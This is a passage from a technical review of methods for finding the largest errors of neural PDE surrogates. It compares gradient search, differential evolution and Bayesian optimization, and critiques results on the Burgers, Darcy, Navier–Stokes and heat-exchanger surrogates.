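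(∂u/∂aᵢ)ᵀ e = −λᵀ (∂A/∂aᵢ) u

for every cell i. For a single cell with a·u = 1 and a = 3, we get u = 1/3 and λ = e/3, so the formula gives −e/9, which matches the derivative of 1/a. One extra linear solve is therefore enough for the derivatives of thousands of cells.

A time-dependent solver is a chain of steps, zₙ₊₁ = Φ(zₙ). The adjoint starts with the error at the final time and works backwards:

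z̄ₙ = DΦ(zₙ)ᵀ z̄ₙ₊₁

Its value at time zero is DGᵀe. If the solver's code uses a library such as JAX or PyTorch, automatic differentiation does all this without extra programming. The surrogate can use a different library from the solver. Sun's fastest set-up for Burgers paired a JAX solver with a PyTorch surrogate and took 87 seconds for 100 search steps, including 0.13 seconds to move data between them. With PyTorch for both, the same search took 210 seconds.

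Some older solvers come with a hand-written adjoint, which works equally well if it gives the derivative with respect to the input being searched. An adjoint for a few design parameters doesn't give the derivative with respect to an initial field. Without a suitable adjoint, a searcher could estimate the derivatives by raising and lowering each entry of the input in turn. For a 256 × 256 field, this takes 131,072 solver runs per search step, or almost three days at the 1.84 seconds per run of Sun's solver.

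### Why stored time steps fill the memory

The backward pass uses every state zₙ again, in reverse order. An ordinary forward run can overwrite each state once it has computed the next, but a run followed by a backward pass has to store them all or recompute them later. Sun's JAX solver for Navier–Stokes used 46 MiB of memory for a plain forward run and 32 GiB with the backward pass. The 4,001 vorticity fields account for only about 1 GiB of the 32 GiB. Most of the rest is intermediate results within each time step, such as Fourier transforms, velocities and products.

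Sun's timings for one gradient on one input show how the cost depends on the equation:

| | Darcy | Burgers | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 85 × 85 | 1,024 | 256 × 256 |
| Time steps | none | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Forward pass | 0.010 s | 0.16 s | 1.86 s |
| Backward pass | 0.020 s | 0.29 s | 3.83 s |

The Darcy times cover the solver alone. The Navier–Stokes times were measured on a faster graphics card than the Burgers times, so the gap between the two is larger than the measurements show. The surrogate took only 0.02 of the 1.86 seconds in the Navier–Stokes forward pass, so a search on the re-solved error loses nearly all of the surrogate's speed advantage.

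Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only some of the states and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. For Navier–Stokes, Sun stored every 20th state, which cut the memory for the search from 20.7 to 5.3 GiB and raised the time per search step from 7.2 to 8.3 seconds. In a simple model, storing K of N states leaves segments of N/K steps to hold in memory one at a time, so memory use is proportional to K + N/K, which is smallest at K = √N. For 4,000 steps, this gives segments of about 63 steps, but segments of 20 were the fastest that Sun measured, because real time steps have overheads that the model leaves out.

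Even with checkpointing, a 50-step search on one Navier–Stokes input took about seven minutes. Ten restarts on each of 100 test inputs would take almost five days on the same card, or about a day and a half in batches of six. Sun estimates that the states alone would take up 250 GiB for a three-dimensional grid of 256 × 256 × 256.

### What a blocked solver gradient loses

A search can use less computation by treating the solver's output as a constant when it computes the gradient, which leaves only the term DFᵀe. It still runs the solver at every step, so it measures the error correctly at each point, but its direction doesn't account for how the correct solution changes with the input.

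In a simple example, the surrogate is F = 1 + 10δ₁ + δ₂, the solver is G = 11δ₁, and the Euclidean budget is 1. The error is F − G = 1 − δ₁ + δ₂. The blocked gradient points along (10, 1) because the surrogate responds most strongly to δ₁. A full-budget step in that direction raises the solver's output more than the surrogate's, so the error falls from 1 to about 0.1. The full gradient points along (−1, 1), and a step of the same size in that direction raises the error to about 2.4.

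Something similar happened in Sun's Burgers tests on 50 inputs, with a viscosity of 0.001 and 100 search steps. Before any perturbation, the mean squared error was 1.02 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the error after the search, in the same units of 10⁻⁴:

| Budget ε | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver gradient blocked | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Full gradient | 1.28 | 1.63 | 2.73 | 4.50 | 7.09 |

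When the solver's gradient was blocked, the search made the surrogate more accurate on average, and a larger budget strengthened this effect. The budget appears to limit the plain Euclidean norm of the perturbation over 1,024 points. If so, ε = 1 changes a typical point by about 0.03, on inputs that range from 0 to 1. Sun also found that the FNO and the solver respond most strongly to nearly the same input patterns. A search that follows only the surrogate's response tends to pick those patterns, which make the two outputs change together.

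Blocking the gradient made each Burgers step almost four times faster and cut the memory for a batch of 50 from 3.4 to 0.35 GiB. Using the saved time for more steps wouldn't help much, because they would follow the same wrong direction. On Darcy, there is little reason to block the gradient. The full gradient made each step only 40% slower, and with 875 flips allowed (about 12% of the cells), it reached an error of 0.087, compared with 0.023 for the blocked gradient.

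The Navier–Stokes case is more complicated because the surrogate receives ten frames of vorticity. Sun perturbs only the first frame and lets the solver compute the other nine, so the solver affects the surrogate's input as well as the correct answer. The full gradient gave the highest average error at the three smaller budgets. At the largest budget, a version that blocked the gradient through five of the nine computed frames gave a slightly higher average error, 330 against 325, and the full gradient gave the highest error on only three of 20 inputs. Following a correct gradient is guaranteed to increase the error only if the steps are small enough, and the steps were largest at that budget.

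For a solver that offers no derivatives, the alternative is a search that uses no gradients, such as differential evolution.

### Gradual steps or a jump to the edge

PGD builds up its perturbation gradually. Sun compared it with a replacement rule, which discards the old perturbation at every step and jumps to the edge of the budget in the current steepest direction s:

gradual: δ ← project(δ + α s)

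replacement: δ ← ε s

Under a per-point limit, the first jump from zero is exactly the fast gradient sign method, and later jumps repeat it with the gradient at the latest point. For Darcy, where the search flips cells, the gradual rule keeps earlier flips and adds a few more at each step. The replacement rule chooses the whole set again, so it can undo a flip that no longer helps, which is useful because the gradient predicts the effect of a flip poorly.

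On Burgers, the replacement rule reached the edge of the budget in a few steps and soon found large errors. The gradual rule took many steps to move outwards, but it eventually found errors as large, and in a few settings slightly larger. Replacement was also fast and effective on Darcy. On Navier–Stokes, however, gradual steps of fixed length reached much larger errors than replacement.

Sun attributes the difference to the width of the high-error region, the part of the budget where the error is close to its maximum. To measure this width for Burgers, he took the final perturbations from the two rules and computed the error at 17 points along an arc between them, on the edge of the budget. The errors at the two ends were 7.07 (replacement) and 6.34 (gradual), and the error was at least 6.17 at every point tested. The region is broad, at least in this direction, so a rough jump is likely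 to land in it.

For three Navier–Stokes inputs, the average error was 85 at the replacement end of the arc and 255 at the gradual end. Only one of nine points on the arc came within 5% of the gradual result, presumably the gradual end itself. Two further inputs gave similar results. After the search first reached the edge, the error averaged over the three inputs rose by another 43 under the gradual rule and fell by 51 under the replacement rule. The replacement rule seems to overshoot a narrow region because its jumps can cross the entire budget, and it has no step size that the searcher could reduce.

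The explanation fits the measurements, but they cover only five Navier–Stokes inputs, and each arc is a single curve in a space of 65,536 dimensions. A searcher who doesn't know the width in advance can run both rules and report the larger error. Because the error can fall after the search reaches the edge, it is also better to keep the worst input found along the way, as in step 6, than the last one.

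### An antecedent in reduced-order modeling

Engineers searched fast approximate models for their worst errors well before neural surrogates became common. Bui-Thanh, Willcox and Ghattas (2008) did this for reduced-order models in *Model Reduction for Large-Scale Systems with High-Dimensional Parametric Input Space*. A reduced-order model still solves the original equation, but restricts the solution to combinations of a few stored full solutions. It can fail at parameter values where no such combination is close to the true solution.

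They chose each new full solution to add by maximizing ½‖y − yᵣ‖² over parameter values between fixed bounds, where y is the full model's output and yᵣ is the reduced model's. This objective is the re-solved error with parameters in place of a field. They computed the gradient by solving adjoint equations for both models, and a Newton-type method also used the objective's curvature. Each search started from a random point away from the earlier samples. They then ran the full model at the worst point found, added its solution to the store, and searched again.

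The test problem was a cooling fin with 17,899 grid points and 11 or 21 variable parameters, including conductivities and dimensions. The output was the fin's mean temperature. An existing method instead evaluated 10,000 preset parameter points in each round and picked the worst. With 21 parameters and 100 rounds, that took 8.33 hours, while the gradient search took 0.58 hours. For the larger reduced models, the gradient search also left a maximum error about ten times smaller. (The maximum is itself an estimate, taken over 100,000 random points.)

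Both methods in that comparison used the equation's residual as a substitute for the true error because it takes less computation. Searching on the true error took about ten times as many slow matrix factorizations. With 11 parameters, it gave better reduced models of the same size, but with 21 parameters the advantage disappeared as the models grew. Bui-Thanh and colleagues suggest that the error develops more local maxima as the reduced model improves, so a gradient search is more likely to stop at one below the largest error.

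### The first adversarial study of the FNO

Adesoji and Chen applied PGD to neural operators in a paper for a 2022 workshop on socially responsible machine learning. They trained FNOs on 1,024 examples and attacked them with perturbations of at most ε at each point, using ten steps of size ε/10 and ten restarts. They varied ε from 0.01 to 5 and reported the mean squared error over 100 random test inputs.

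Their upper budgets are very large. A change of 5 is several times the size of a typical initial velocity in the Burgers benchmark, and in the Darcy benchmark it could turn a permeability of 3 into −2, which is impossible. The search was short, taking ten steps of ε/10 from zero. An entry reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, and one reversal leaves it at 0.8ε. Sun also used steps of ε/10 on Burgers but took 100 of them.

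Adesoji and Chen state the re-solved error as their objective, but they couldn't compute it directly for Burgers and Darcy. Their solver needed an input on the full grid, whereas the search perturbed the FNO's input, which kept only every eighth point and didn't determine the values in between. They therefore generated 5,000 random full-grid fields for Burgers and 10,000 for Darcy, and reduced them to the coarse grid. For each perturbed input, they picked the field b whose coarse version was closest and used the solver's solution for b as the correct answer.

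The measured error is thus ‖F(a + δ) − G(b)‖². Even a perfect surrogate would have an error of ‖G(a + δ) − G(b)‖² by this measure, and a larger perturbation generally makes a close match harder to find. A few thousand fields also cover the possible inputs only sparsely. If a field has ten independent coefficients, 5,000 fields allow only two or three values for each. Adesoji and Chen acknowledge that a perturbed Burgers input can be very different from its nearest field, and that 10,000 fields may be too few for a good match on Darcy. Some of the rise in error on these two problems must therefore come from poor matches, but their results don't show how much.

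The nearest field also weakens the search because it doesn't supply the solver's derivative. Sun imitated the procedure on Burgers with collections of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 fields, and measured the results with the true solver. At a budget of 1, the errors were 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, so a larger collection hardly helped. The full gradient reached 7.1 × 10⁻⁴. Using the nearest field can therefore inflate the measured error when the match is poor, but it makes the search miss worse inputs. The procedure also retrains the FNO on the nearest fields, so the final numbers may not apply to the network that the search attacked.

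The Navier–Stokes test avoided this problem by running the solver directly on the perturbed input, but the paper describes the outcome in three different ways. According to the abstract, robustness falls rapidly as perturbations grow, "particularly in non-simplistic cases like the 2D Darcy and the Navier cases". The results text reports that the mean squared error grew about 40% more slowly than ε on Navier–Stokes, but 80% faster than ε on Burgers and 50% faster on Darcy, and suggests that the Navier–Stokes model may be more robust than the others. The conclusion describes the Burgers and Darcy curves as roughly quadratic and the Navier–Stokes curve as seemingly cubic, and presents this as a sign that sensitivity increases with problem complexity.

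The error can't grow both more slowly than ε and like ε³, since doubling the budget would multiply it by less than 2 in the first case and by 8 in the second. "Cubic" may refer to the bends in the plotted curve, which the results text describes as "more dynamic" than the other two. In Sun's later Navier–Stokes tests, which used a different network and a Euclidean limit, each doubling of the budget multiplied the final error by 1.2 to 1.5, and so the squared error by at most 2.2, far below the factor of 8 for cubic growth. The quadratic curves don't mean that the surrogate becomes more sensitive as the perturbation grows, because the squared error grows like ε² even when the error itself grows in proportion to ε.

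## Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimization

A searcher often has no usable gradient. A vendor may sell a surrogate as a service that returns predictions but keeps its weights private. The solver may be a commercial program without an adjoint, and the surrogate's gradient alone can then lead the search the wrong way, as it did on Burgers. In other cases the derivative exists but is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide the search. This happens when software rounds a temperature to the nearest 0.1 K before it reaches the surrogate, because a tiny change usually has no effect. It also happens when the objective counts the grid points where the error exceeds some limit. Discrete choices, such as which cells to flip or which sensors to corrupt, have no derivative.

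If the surrogate's weights are private, the searcher can still estimate the gradient by raising one input at a time, which is practical when there are few inputs. With 102 inputs, each step takes 103 evaluations, so 100 steps of PGD take 10,300. Differential evolution and Bayesian optimization use only the value of the objective at each trial, not its gradient.

### Differential evolution step by step

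Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones from the differences between old ones. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, used it to attack four surrogates of a heat exchanger. Each surrogate takes 102 numbers: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature, and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall. They rescale these numbers so that 0 is the training mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The search may replace up to k of them, with k = 1, 3, 5 or 10, by new values between −1 and 1. Its objective is the relative prediction change,

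‖F(a + δ) − F(a)‖ / ‖F(a)‖

which doesn't involve the solver. A candidate is a list of k pairs, each with a position p and a new value v:

z = (p₁, v₁, …, pₖ, vₖ)

Even with ten changed entries, the search therefore has only 20 variables. It runs as follows.

1. Create 40k candidates, spread evenly over the possible positions and values.
2. Decode each candidate by rounding its positions to whole numbers and inserting its values into the input. Run the surrogate and compute the objective.
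3. For each candidate z, pick two others, r and s, at random. Form a trial t = b + w(r − s), where b is the best candidate so far and w is a random weight between 0.5 and 1.
4. Cut off any position or value that lies outside its range.
5. Evaluate t, and let it replace z if its objective is higher.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for up to 150 generations, or stop early if the best result has stalled for 30.
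7. Keep the best positions fixed and refine the values with a local optimizer.

(Most versions also mix each trial with the old candidate z, entry by entry. Roy and colleagues set the mixing probability so that the trial keeps all its own entries.)

If k = 1 and inputs 1, 2 and 3 are the velocity, the temperature and the first heat-flux value, then a best candidate of (2.2, 0.9) sets the temperature to 0.9. With r = (40, 0.3), s = (38.5, −0.1) and w = 0.6, the trial is (3.1, 1.14). It sets the first heat-flux value to 1, because 3.1 rounds to 3 and 1.14 is cut off at 1. Early on, the candidates are far apart, so the differences r − s are large and the trials range widely. As the population gathers around good candidates, the steps shrink without a preset schedule.

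This arithmetic treats consecutive positions as similar. That is reasonable along the wall, where positions 50 and 51 are adjacent points, but not for positions 2 and 3, which are a temperature and a heat flux. Numbering a two-dimensional grid row by row would put vertically adjacent cells a whole row apart, so a search over Darcy cells would do better with separate row and column variables.

### How many evaluations it takes

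With 40 candidates per changed entry and 150 generations, the search makes up to 6,000 evaluations for one changed entry, 18,000 for three, 30,000 for five and 60,000 for ten. The first population adds another 40 per changed entry, and the final refinement adds a few more. Searches with up to five changed entries typically converged after 80 to 120 generations. This many evaluations is practical because each surrogate run takes about 2 milliseconds. Roy and colleagues report 30 seconds per search for one entry and five minutes for ten.

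A search over one entry doesn't need evolution, because a plain grid search could try each of the 102 entries at 58 different values in 6,000 evaluations. With three entries, there are 171,700 possible sets of positions, so 18,000 evaluations can't try each set even once, and the search has to use the results from earlier candidates to choose new ones.

The success rate varied little over five runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 2.8 percentage points, but repeated runs can all miss the same input. On the POD-DeepONet surrogate, the search changed the prediction by more than 20% for 73.6% of inputs when it could change up to three entries, and for 71.9% when it could change up to five or ten. Any change to three entries is also allowed when the limit is higher, so the true share can't fall as the limit rises. The search must have missed some successful changes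 when it had more variables to handle.

Differential evolution can also find re-solved error if the solver is fast. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* used it to place the Gaussian bump described earlier on Burgers initial conditions, searching over only the bump's centre and height. An ordinary DeepONet's error against the solver rose from 3.27% on clean inputs to 12.15% on the perturbed ones. Both figures come from a single run.

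### When every evaluation needs the solver

One heat-exchanger simulation took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor. Re-running the simulation for 6,000 evaluations would take at least 4,500 hours in sequence, or about half a year, for one input with one changed entry. With ten changed entries, the search would take more than five years. Even the one-entry search would need nearly four times as many simulations as the 1,546 in the whole data set.

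The 40 trials of a generation don't depend on one another, so forty such machines working in parallel could finish the one-entry search in about 113 hours, although the total computation stays the same. A compromise that needs less computation is to search with the surrogate alone and run the solver only on the ten largest prediction changes. This would reveal which of those changes are errors, but it would miss inputs where the true solution changes and the surrogate's prediction barely does.

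### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization tries to get more out of each costly evaluation. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, describes it as a cycle between a statistical model and an acquisition function, a rule for choosing the next trial. (The tutorial calls the statistical model a "surrogate", but here that word is reserved for the network under test.) Applied to the re-solved error, the cycle would be:

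1. Run the solver and the neural surrogate on a few inputs spread over the allowed range, and record the errors.
2. Fit the statistical model to all errors recorded so far. For any untried input, it gives an expected error m and an uncertainty s.
3. Find the input with the highest acquisition value. This step uses only the statistical model, so it can compare thousands of inputs.
4. Run the solver and the surrogate on that input, add the error to the record, and return to step 2.

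The usual statistical model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar errors. A common choice for the correlation between two inputs is

c(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the distance over which the error changes appreciably. Suppose the errors have been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. After trials x₁ to x_N with errors y, the model gives

m(x) = c(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ y and s²(x) = 1 − c(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ c(x)

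Here c(x) lists the correlations between x and the trials, and C contains the correlations among the trials. After a single trial with error 2, for example, an input at distance ℓ from it has m = 1.2 and s = 0.8. At distance 3ℓ, m and s are almost exactly 0 and 1, their values before the trial.

One popular acquisition function is the expected improvement. It averages the amount by which a new trial would beat the largest error found so far, y*, and counts a failure to beat it as zero:

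(m − y*) Φ(q) + s φ(q), with q = (m − y*)/s

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Suppose the largest error so far is 10%. An input with an expected error of 9.5% and an uncertainty of 0.5 points has an expected improvement of 0.04 points. An input with an expected error of only 7% but an uncertainty of 4 points has 0.52, so the search tries that one next. The tutorial calls the two motives exploitation, which favours inputs with a high expected result, and exploration, which favours poorly known ones.

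The method becomes less effective as the number of variables grows. If each of n variables ranges from −1 to 1, two random inputs are typically √(2n/3) apart, which is 1.2 for two variables and 8.2 for 100. With ℓ = 1, the correlation at that distance is about 0.5 for two variables and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 100. With 100 variables, nearly every untried input therefore has the same m and s, and so the same acquisition value. A larger ℓ helps only if the error changes slowly. As a rule of thumb, the standard method works up to about 20 variables. Running it for longer is also difficult, because the matrix C would have 3.6 billion entries after 60,000 trials.

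*ORTHOBO* (2026), a paper on tuning the settings of machine-learning models, lists further ways the method can fail. The assumed smoothness may not match the real objective, which biases both m and s. Acquisition values may also be so small or so similar across inputs that optimizing them becomes unstable. Both problems seem likely for surrogate errors. In Sun's Navier–Stokes tests, the inputs with the largest errors filled only a narrow part of the budget, and a statistical model that assumes a smooth error could easily miss such a region.

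Bayesian optimization should be useful when the solver is slow and there are few variables. The heat exchanger meets both conditions if the search varies only the three numbers that generate all its training inputs: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature, and the peak of a sine-shaped heat-flux profile. If 200 trials were enough, the solver runs would take 150 to 300 hours in sequence, compared with at least 4,500 for the one-entry evolutionary search. The result would be the worst error within the normal operating range, which many engineers would find more useful than the worst error under tampering with individual entries. The method would also suit the two-parameter airfoils and the Burgers bump, but would save less time there because their solvers are fast.

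### A search that nobody seems to have run

No published work appears to use Bayesian optimization or CMA-ES to find the worst errors of a PDE surrogate. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a normal distribution and reshapes the distribution around the best ones. Roy and colleagues mention both methods but didn't test either. They preferred differential evolution because its candidates can combine discrete positions with continuous values, without a continuous relaxation of the limit on changed entries. This isn't a strong reason, at least against CMA-ES, because their own search represents positions as continuous numbers and rounds them, and CMA-ES could do the same. For future work, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* suggests assisting differential evolution with a fast approximation of the objective to reduce the number of solver runs.

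In the neighbouring field of learning-based control, *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses Bayesian optimization to search a simulator for conditions under which a learned controller violates a safety requirement. A Gaussian process estimates how well the requirement holds under untried conditions, and the acquisition function selects the trial that should reduce uncertainty the most. The method is "multi-fidelity" because it combines simulators that differ in accuracy and computation time. Coarse and fine grids could serve the same purpose for a PDE. Falsification is easier in one respect than finding the largest error, because it can stop at the first violation, whereas finding a large error doesn't show that no larger one exists.

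The nearest work on PDE surrogates themselves is by Winovich, Daneker and colleagues (2025), in *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations*. Their DeepONet returns two numbers at each point, a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ. Training minimizes

½ (μ − u)²/σ² + ½ log(2πσ²)

where u is the true solution. For a given error, this loss is smallest when σ equals the size of the error. If the network is off by 0.05 but gives σ = 0.01, raising σ to 0.05 lowers the loss by about 10. The network therefore learns to report large uncertainties where its training errors are large, and it does so in a single run, without the cost of training and evaluating several networks. For the FNO, they train a second network to predict the uncertainty.

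Winovich and colleagues use these uncertainties for Bayesian optimization and active learning. Their Bayesian optimization example maximizes a quantity computed from the predicted solution, as an engineer would maximize lift, whereas a search for the worst error would maximize the surrogate's disagreement with the solver. Active learning is closer to such a search. It picks uncertain inputs, runs the solver on them and adds the results to the training data. But it aims to make the surrogate more accurate for the same number of simulations, so large errors matter only as a source of useful training data.

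One could still maximize σ over the allowed inputs and run the solver on the few inputs where it is highest. This would take very few solver runs, but it would find only the errors that the network predicts. Winovich and colleagues acknowledge that their σ mainly captures noise in the data rather than uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, which usually takes several networks or Bayesian training to capture. The search needs to detect that uncertainty, because a deterministic solver has no such noise. Their paper does report accurate uncertainties on unfamiliar types of input when the training set is large enough. Bayesian training estimates uncertainty about a network's weights, but Singh and colleagues point out that this doesn't explicitly represent the systematic error that comes from a restrictive architecture or imperfect training. All plausible versions of the network could then give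 the same wrong answer.

### Gradient, evolutionary and random search compared

Roy and colleagues compared differential evolution with PGD and random changes on their four surrogates, all relatives of DeepONet. POD-DeepONet builds its prediction from a fixed set of shapes extracted from the training solutions, and S-DeepONet processes the heat-flux profile as a sequence. MIMONet and NOMAD combine the branch and trunk outputs through another network. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which each search changed the prediction by more than 30% when allowed to change at most 1, 3, 5 and 10 entries, in that order.

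| Surrogate | PGD | Differential evolution, compared with PGD | Differential evolution, all 310 test inputs | Random changes, all 310 test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0, 10, 10, 36 | 12, 16, 30, 36 | 9, 13, 23, 36 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 |
| NOMAD | 16, 30, 44, 82 | 12, 22, 50, 66 | 9, 23, 48, 62 | 0, 0, 0.6, 1.6 |
| POD-DeepONet | 6, 0, 6, 6 | 34, 34, 34, 34 | 25, 25, 28, 30 | 0.6, 1.9, 3.9, 8.7 |
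| S-DeepONet | 8, 6, 22, 44 | 26, 94, 100, 100 | 17, 95, 100, 100 | 0.3, 1.0, 3.9, 8.7 |

The percentages in the PGD comparison are all multiples of 2, which suggests a sample of 50 inputs. NOMAD's 82% against 66% would then be a difference of eight inputs.

Random search did poorly, but it had only 50 trials per input, while differential evolution had thousands. With one changed entry, 6,000 random trials would test each of the 102 positions about 59 times, and the highest value tried at each would typically fall within 0.03 of the limit. With as many trials, random search should therefore come close to differential evolution. The comparison is more convincing for S-DeepONet with three changed entries, where the success rates were 95% for differential evolution and 1% for random search. If success depends on one particular set of three positions, 18,000 random trials would have only about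 a 10% chance of including it.

PGD's poor results on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet are harder to interpret, because gradient steps don't combine easily with a limit on the number of changed entries. The simplest sparse version of PGD takes an ordinary step and then keeps only the k most useful changes. Zhong and Liu (2024) explain in *Sparse-PGD* that this version tends to get trapped at a local maximum because the set of allowed changes isn't convex, meaning that the average of two allowed changes may not be allowed. If only one entry may change, for example, averaging changes to two different entries alters both. Their alternative for image classifiers stores positions and values separately. Gradient steps adjust a continuous score for each position, and only the k positions with the highest scores count. These positions can get stuck too, since small changes in the scores rarely alter the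 ranking, so the search draws new random scores if the positions stay the same for three steps without success. The simple version can still be strong. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), it was the best of the attacks that need little computation, and on handwritten digits it beat every other attack tested once it could change four pixels or more.

Roy and colleagues ran PGD with random restarts and 100 steps of size 0.01, but they don't describe how they kept it within the limit on changed entries. If each step uses the sign of the gradient, an entry can move at most 1.0 from its starting point, which is half the width of the allowed interval. Differential evolution sets the new value directly, so it can cross the whole interval in one step.

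Other results in the paper also suggest that PGD was not working properly. On POD-DeepONet, PGD changed the prediction by an average of 2% to 6%, less than the 5% to 18% from random changes at the same limits. Roy and colleagues attribute this to flat gradients, but they also report that a linear approximation predicts the effect of one-standard-deviation changes to within 8% on all four surrogates. If so, the gradients are highly informative, and a searcher could handle the one-entry case by testing both ends of each entry's interval, which takes 204 evaluations.

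On NOMAD with one entry, PGD succeeded more often than differential evolution, even though differential evolution had enough evaluations to cover every position and its success rate was the same for all five seeds. The two searches may have had different limits. If so, PGD's higher success rate on NOMAD with ten entries is no more reliable than its lower rates elsewhere.

The comparison shows that differential evolution works on these surrogates without access to their weights, but not that gradients fail on them. The objective is a single number, so one backward pass is enough to compute its gradient, although Roy and colleagues also argue that 15,908 outputs make gradients slow to compute. In their own timings, PGD took 4 to 5 seconds on three of the surrogates and 52 seconds on S-DeepONet, while differential evolution took 30 seconds to five minutes. A searcher who has the weights can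 run both and report the larger error. Zhong and Liu similarly combine their gradient search with a black-box one to test image classifiers.

| | Gradient search | Differential evolution | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | surrogate's weights, plus the solver's derivatives for the full gradient of the re-solved error | outputs only | outputs only |
| Evaluations per input | often 10–100 steps per start, each with a backward pass | up to about 6,000 for one changed entry and 60,000 for ten | usually tens to a few hundred |
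| Number of variables | 65,536 in Sun's Navier–Stokes tests | 2–20 in the heat-exchanger tests | up to about 20 as a rule of thumb |
| Evidence on PDE surrogates | re-solved errors on Burgers, Darcy and Navier–Stokes | prediction changes on a heat exchanger (Roy and colleagues), re-solved errors on Burgers (*Beyond Uniform Sampling*) | apparently no direct test; related use in design and active learning (Winovich and colleagues) |

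## A heat-exchanger case: changing a few inputs to DeepONet-type surrogates

Engineers hope to use neural surrogates in digital twins, models that run alongside equipment and predict its internal state from sensor readings. Roy and colleagues developed their differential-evolution search to find out what happens if someone falsifies a few of those readings. They tested trained networks on simulated data, without any plant, control system or physical sensor. They report that changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raises the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. The networks react strongly to small changes, but much of this reaction may be correct.

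### Three varying numbers behind 102 inputs

The heat exchanger is a rectangular channel with a heated wall. A commercial flow solver produced 1,546 steady solutions, 1,236 for training and 310 for testing. From the 102 inputs, each surrogate predicts the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. The 100 heat-flux values always follow the same curve,

q(z) = q_max · sin(πz/H)

where z is the position along the wall and H is the wall's length. Only the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the peak q_max therefore vary between simulations. The inlet velocity makes up less than 1% of the input entries, but it is one of only three quantities that the solver ever varied.

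Roy and colleagues give the peak heat flux as 8 to 20 kW/m², which doesn't fit their own statistics. They report a mean of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 6.3 kW/m² over all heat-flux entries. Peaks spread evenly from 8 to 20 would give about 8.8 and 5.0, while peaks from 18 to 22 reproduce both published figures. The higher range also agrees with *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which appears to use the same simulations and vary each of the three inputs by 10% in either direction. The calculations below assume peaks from 18 to 22 kW/m².

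All four surrogates have one branch network for the velocity and temperature and another for the heat flux. In S-DeepONet, the heat-flux branch is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads the 100 values one at a time, updates an internal state after each, and passes on only the final state. Surrogates with the same name can differ in design. For example, Roy and colleagues' MIMONet joins the branch outputs end to end, while the MIMONet of Kobayashi and colleagues multiplies them together. The results below therefore may not hold for other networks with the same names.

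### How often the search succeeded

The table gives the percentage of the 310 test inputs on which the search changed the prediction by more than 20%, 30% or 40%. The three numbers in each cell are for at most 1, 3 and 10 changed entries.

| Surrogate | Test error against the solver | Change above 20% | Change above 30% | Change above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 55.8, 67.4, 91.7 | 9.4, 13.1, 36.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
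| NOMAD | 1.28% | 54.2, 80.9, 100 | 8.6, 22.6, 62.3 | 0, 0, 17.1 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 71.3, 73.6, 71.9 | 24.5, 25.2, 29.6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 51.9, 100, 100 | 17.1, 94.5, 100 | 0, 77.7, 99.0 |

By changing three entries, the search moved S-DeepONet's prediction by more than 30% on 94.5% of the inputs, compared with 13% to 25% of the inputs for the other three surrogates. This difference is not visible in the test errors. POD-DeepONet's prediction is the easiest to move by changing a single entry, but changing more entries makes little further difference.

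The headline combines results from different experiments. "Fewer than 1% of the inputs" means one entry out of 102, but 37% to 63% are the largest prediction changes found on each surrogate under any limit. No single-entry change moved any prediction by more than 40%. S-DeepONet's 62.8% required changing at least three entries, and NOMAD's 47.7% required at least five.

Roy and colleagues also applied the successful one-entry changes from each surrogate to the other three. Changes found on S-DeepONet shifted the others' outputs by more than 30% in only 2% to 6% of cases, and the rates for all pairs ranged from 2% to 36%. The researchers suggest that an ensemble of different architectures would therefore resist such attacks.

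The evidence for this is thin. The percentages are consistent with totals of only 8 changes for MIMONet, 11 for NOMAD, 17 for POD-DeepONet and 47 for S-DeepONet, so the 36% is four cases out of 11. The control test, which applied the changes to the surrogate they came from, also gave a puzzling result. A successful change should succeed again, but only 9% to 13% did on three of the four surrogates, compared with 83% on S-DeepONet. MIMONet's changes worked more often on two of the other surrogates than on MIMONet itself. This looks more like a shared response to the same physical change than architecture-specific weaknesses, but eight cases are too few to be sure.

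### Concentration and magnitude of sensitivity

To explain why the surrogates differ, Roy and colleagues examine the Jacobian. Column i of this matrix describes how the whole predicted field responds to input entry i, and its norm sᵢ measures the size of that response. They define the effective perturbation dimension as

d_eff = (Σᵢ sᵢ)² / Σᵢ sᵢ²

d_eff equals 1 if the surrogate responds to only one input entry and 102 if it responds equally to all 102. For five inputs with sensitivities 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 20, so d_eff is 8²/20 = 3.2. A low value means that an attacker can do most of the possible damage by changing only a few entries.

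Doubling every sensitivity leaves d_eff unchanged, so the explanation needs a second factor, the magnitude. Suppose the surrogate is nearly linear over the budget and the columns are orthogonal, so that the responses to different entries neither reinforce nor cancel each other. If k entries may each move by at most ε, the largest relative prediction change is then

(ε‖s‖ / ‖F(a)‖) · ρ(k), with ρ(k) = √(sum of the k largest sᵢ² / sum of all sᵢ²)

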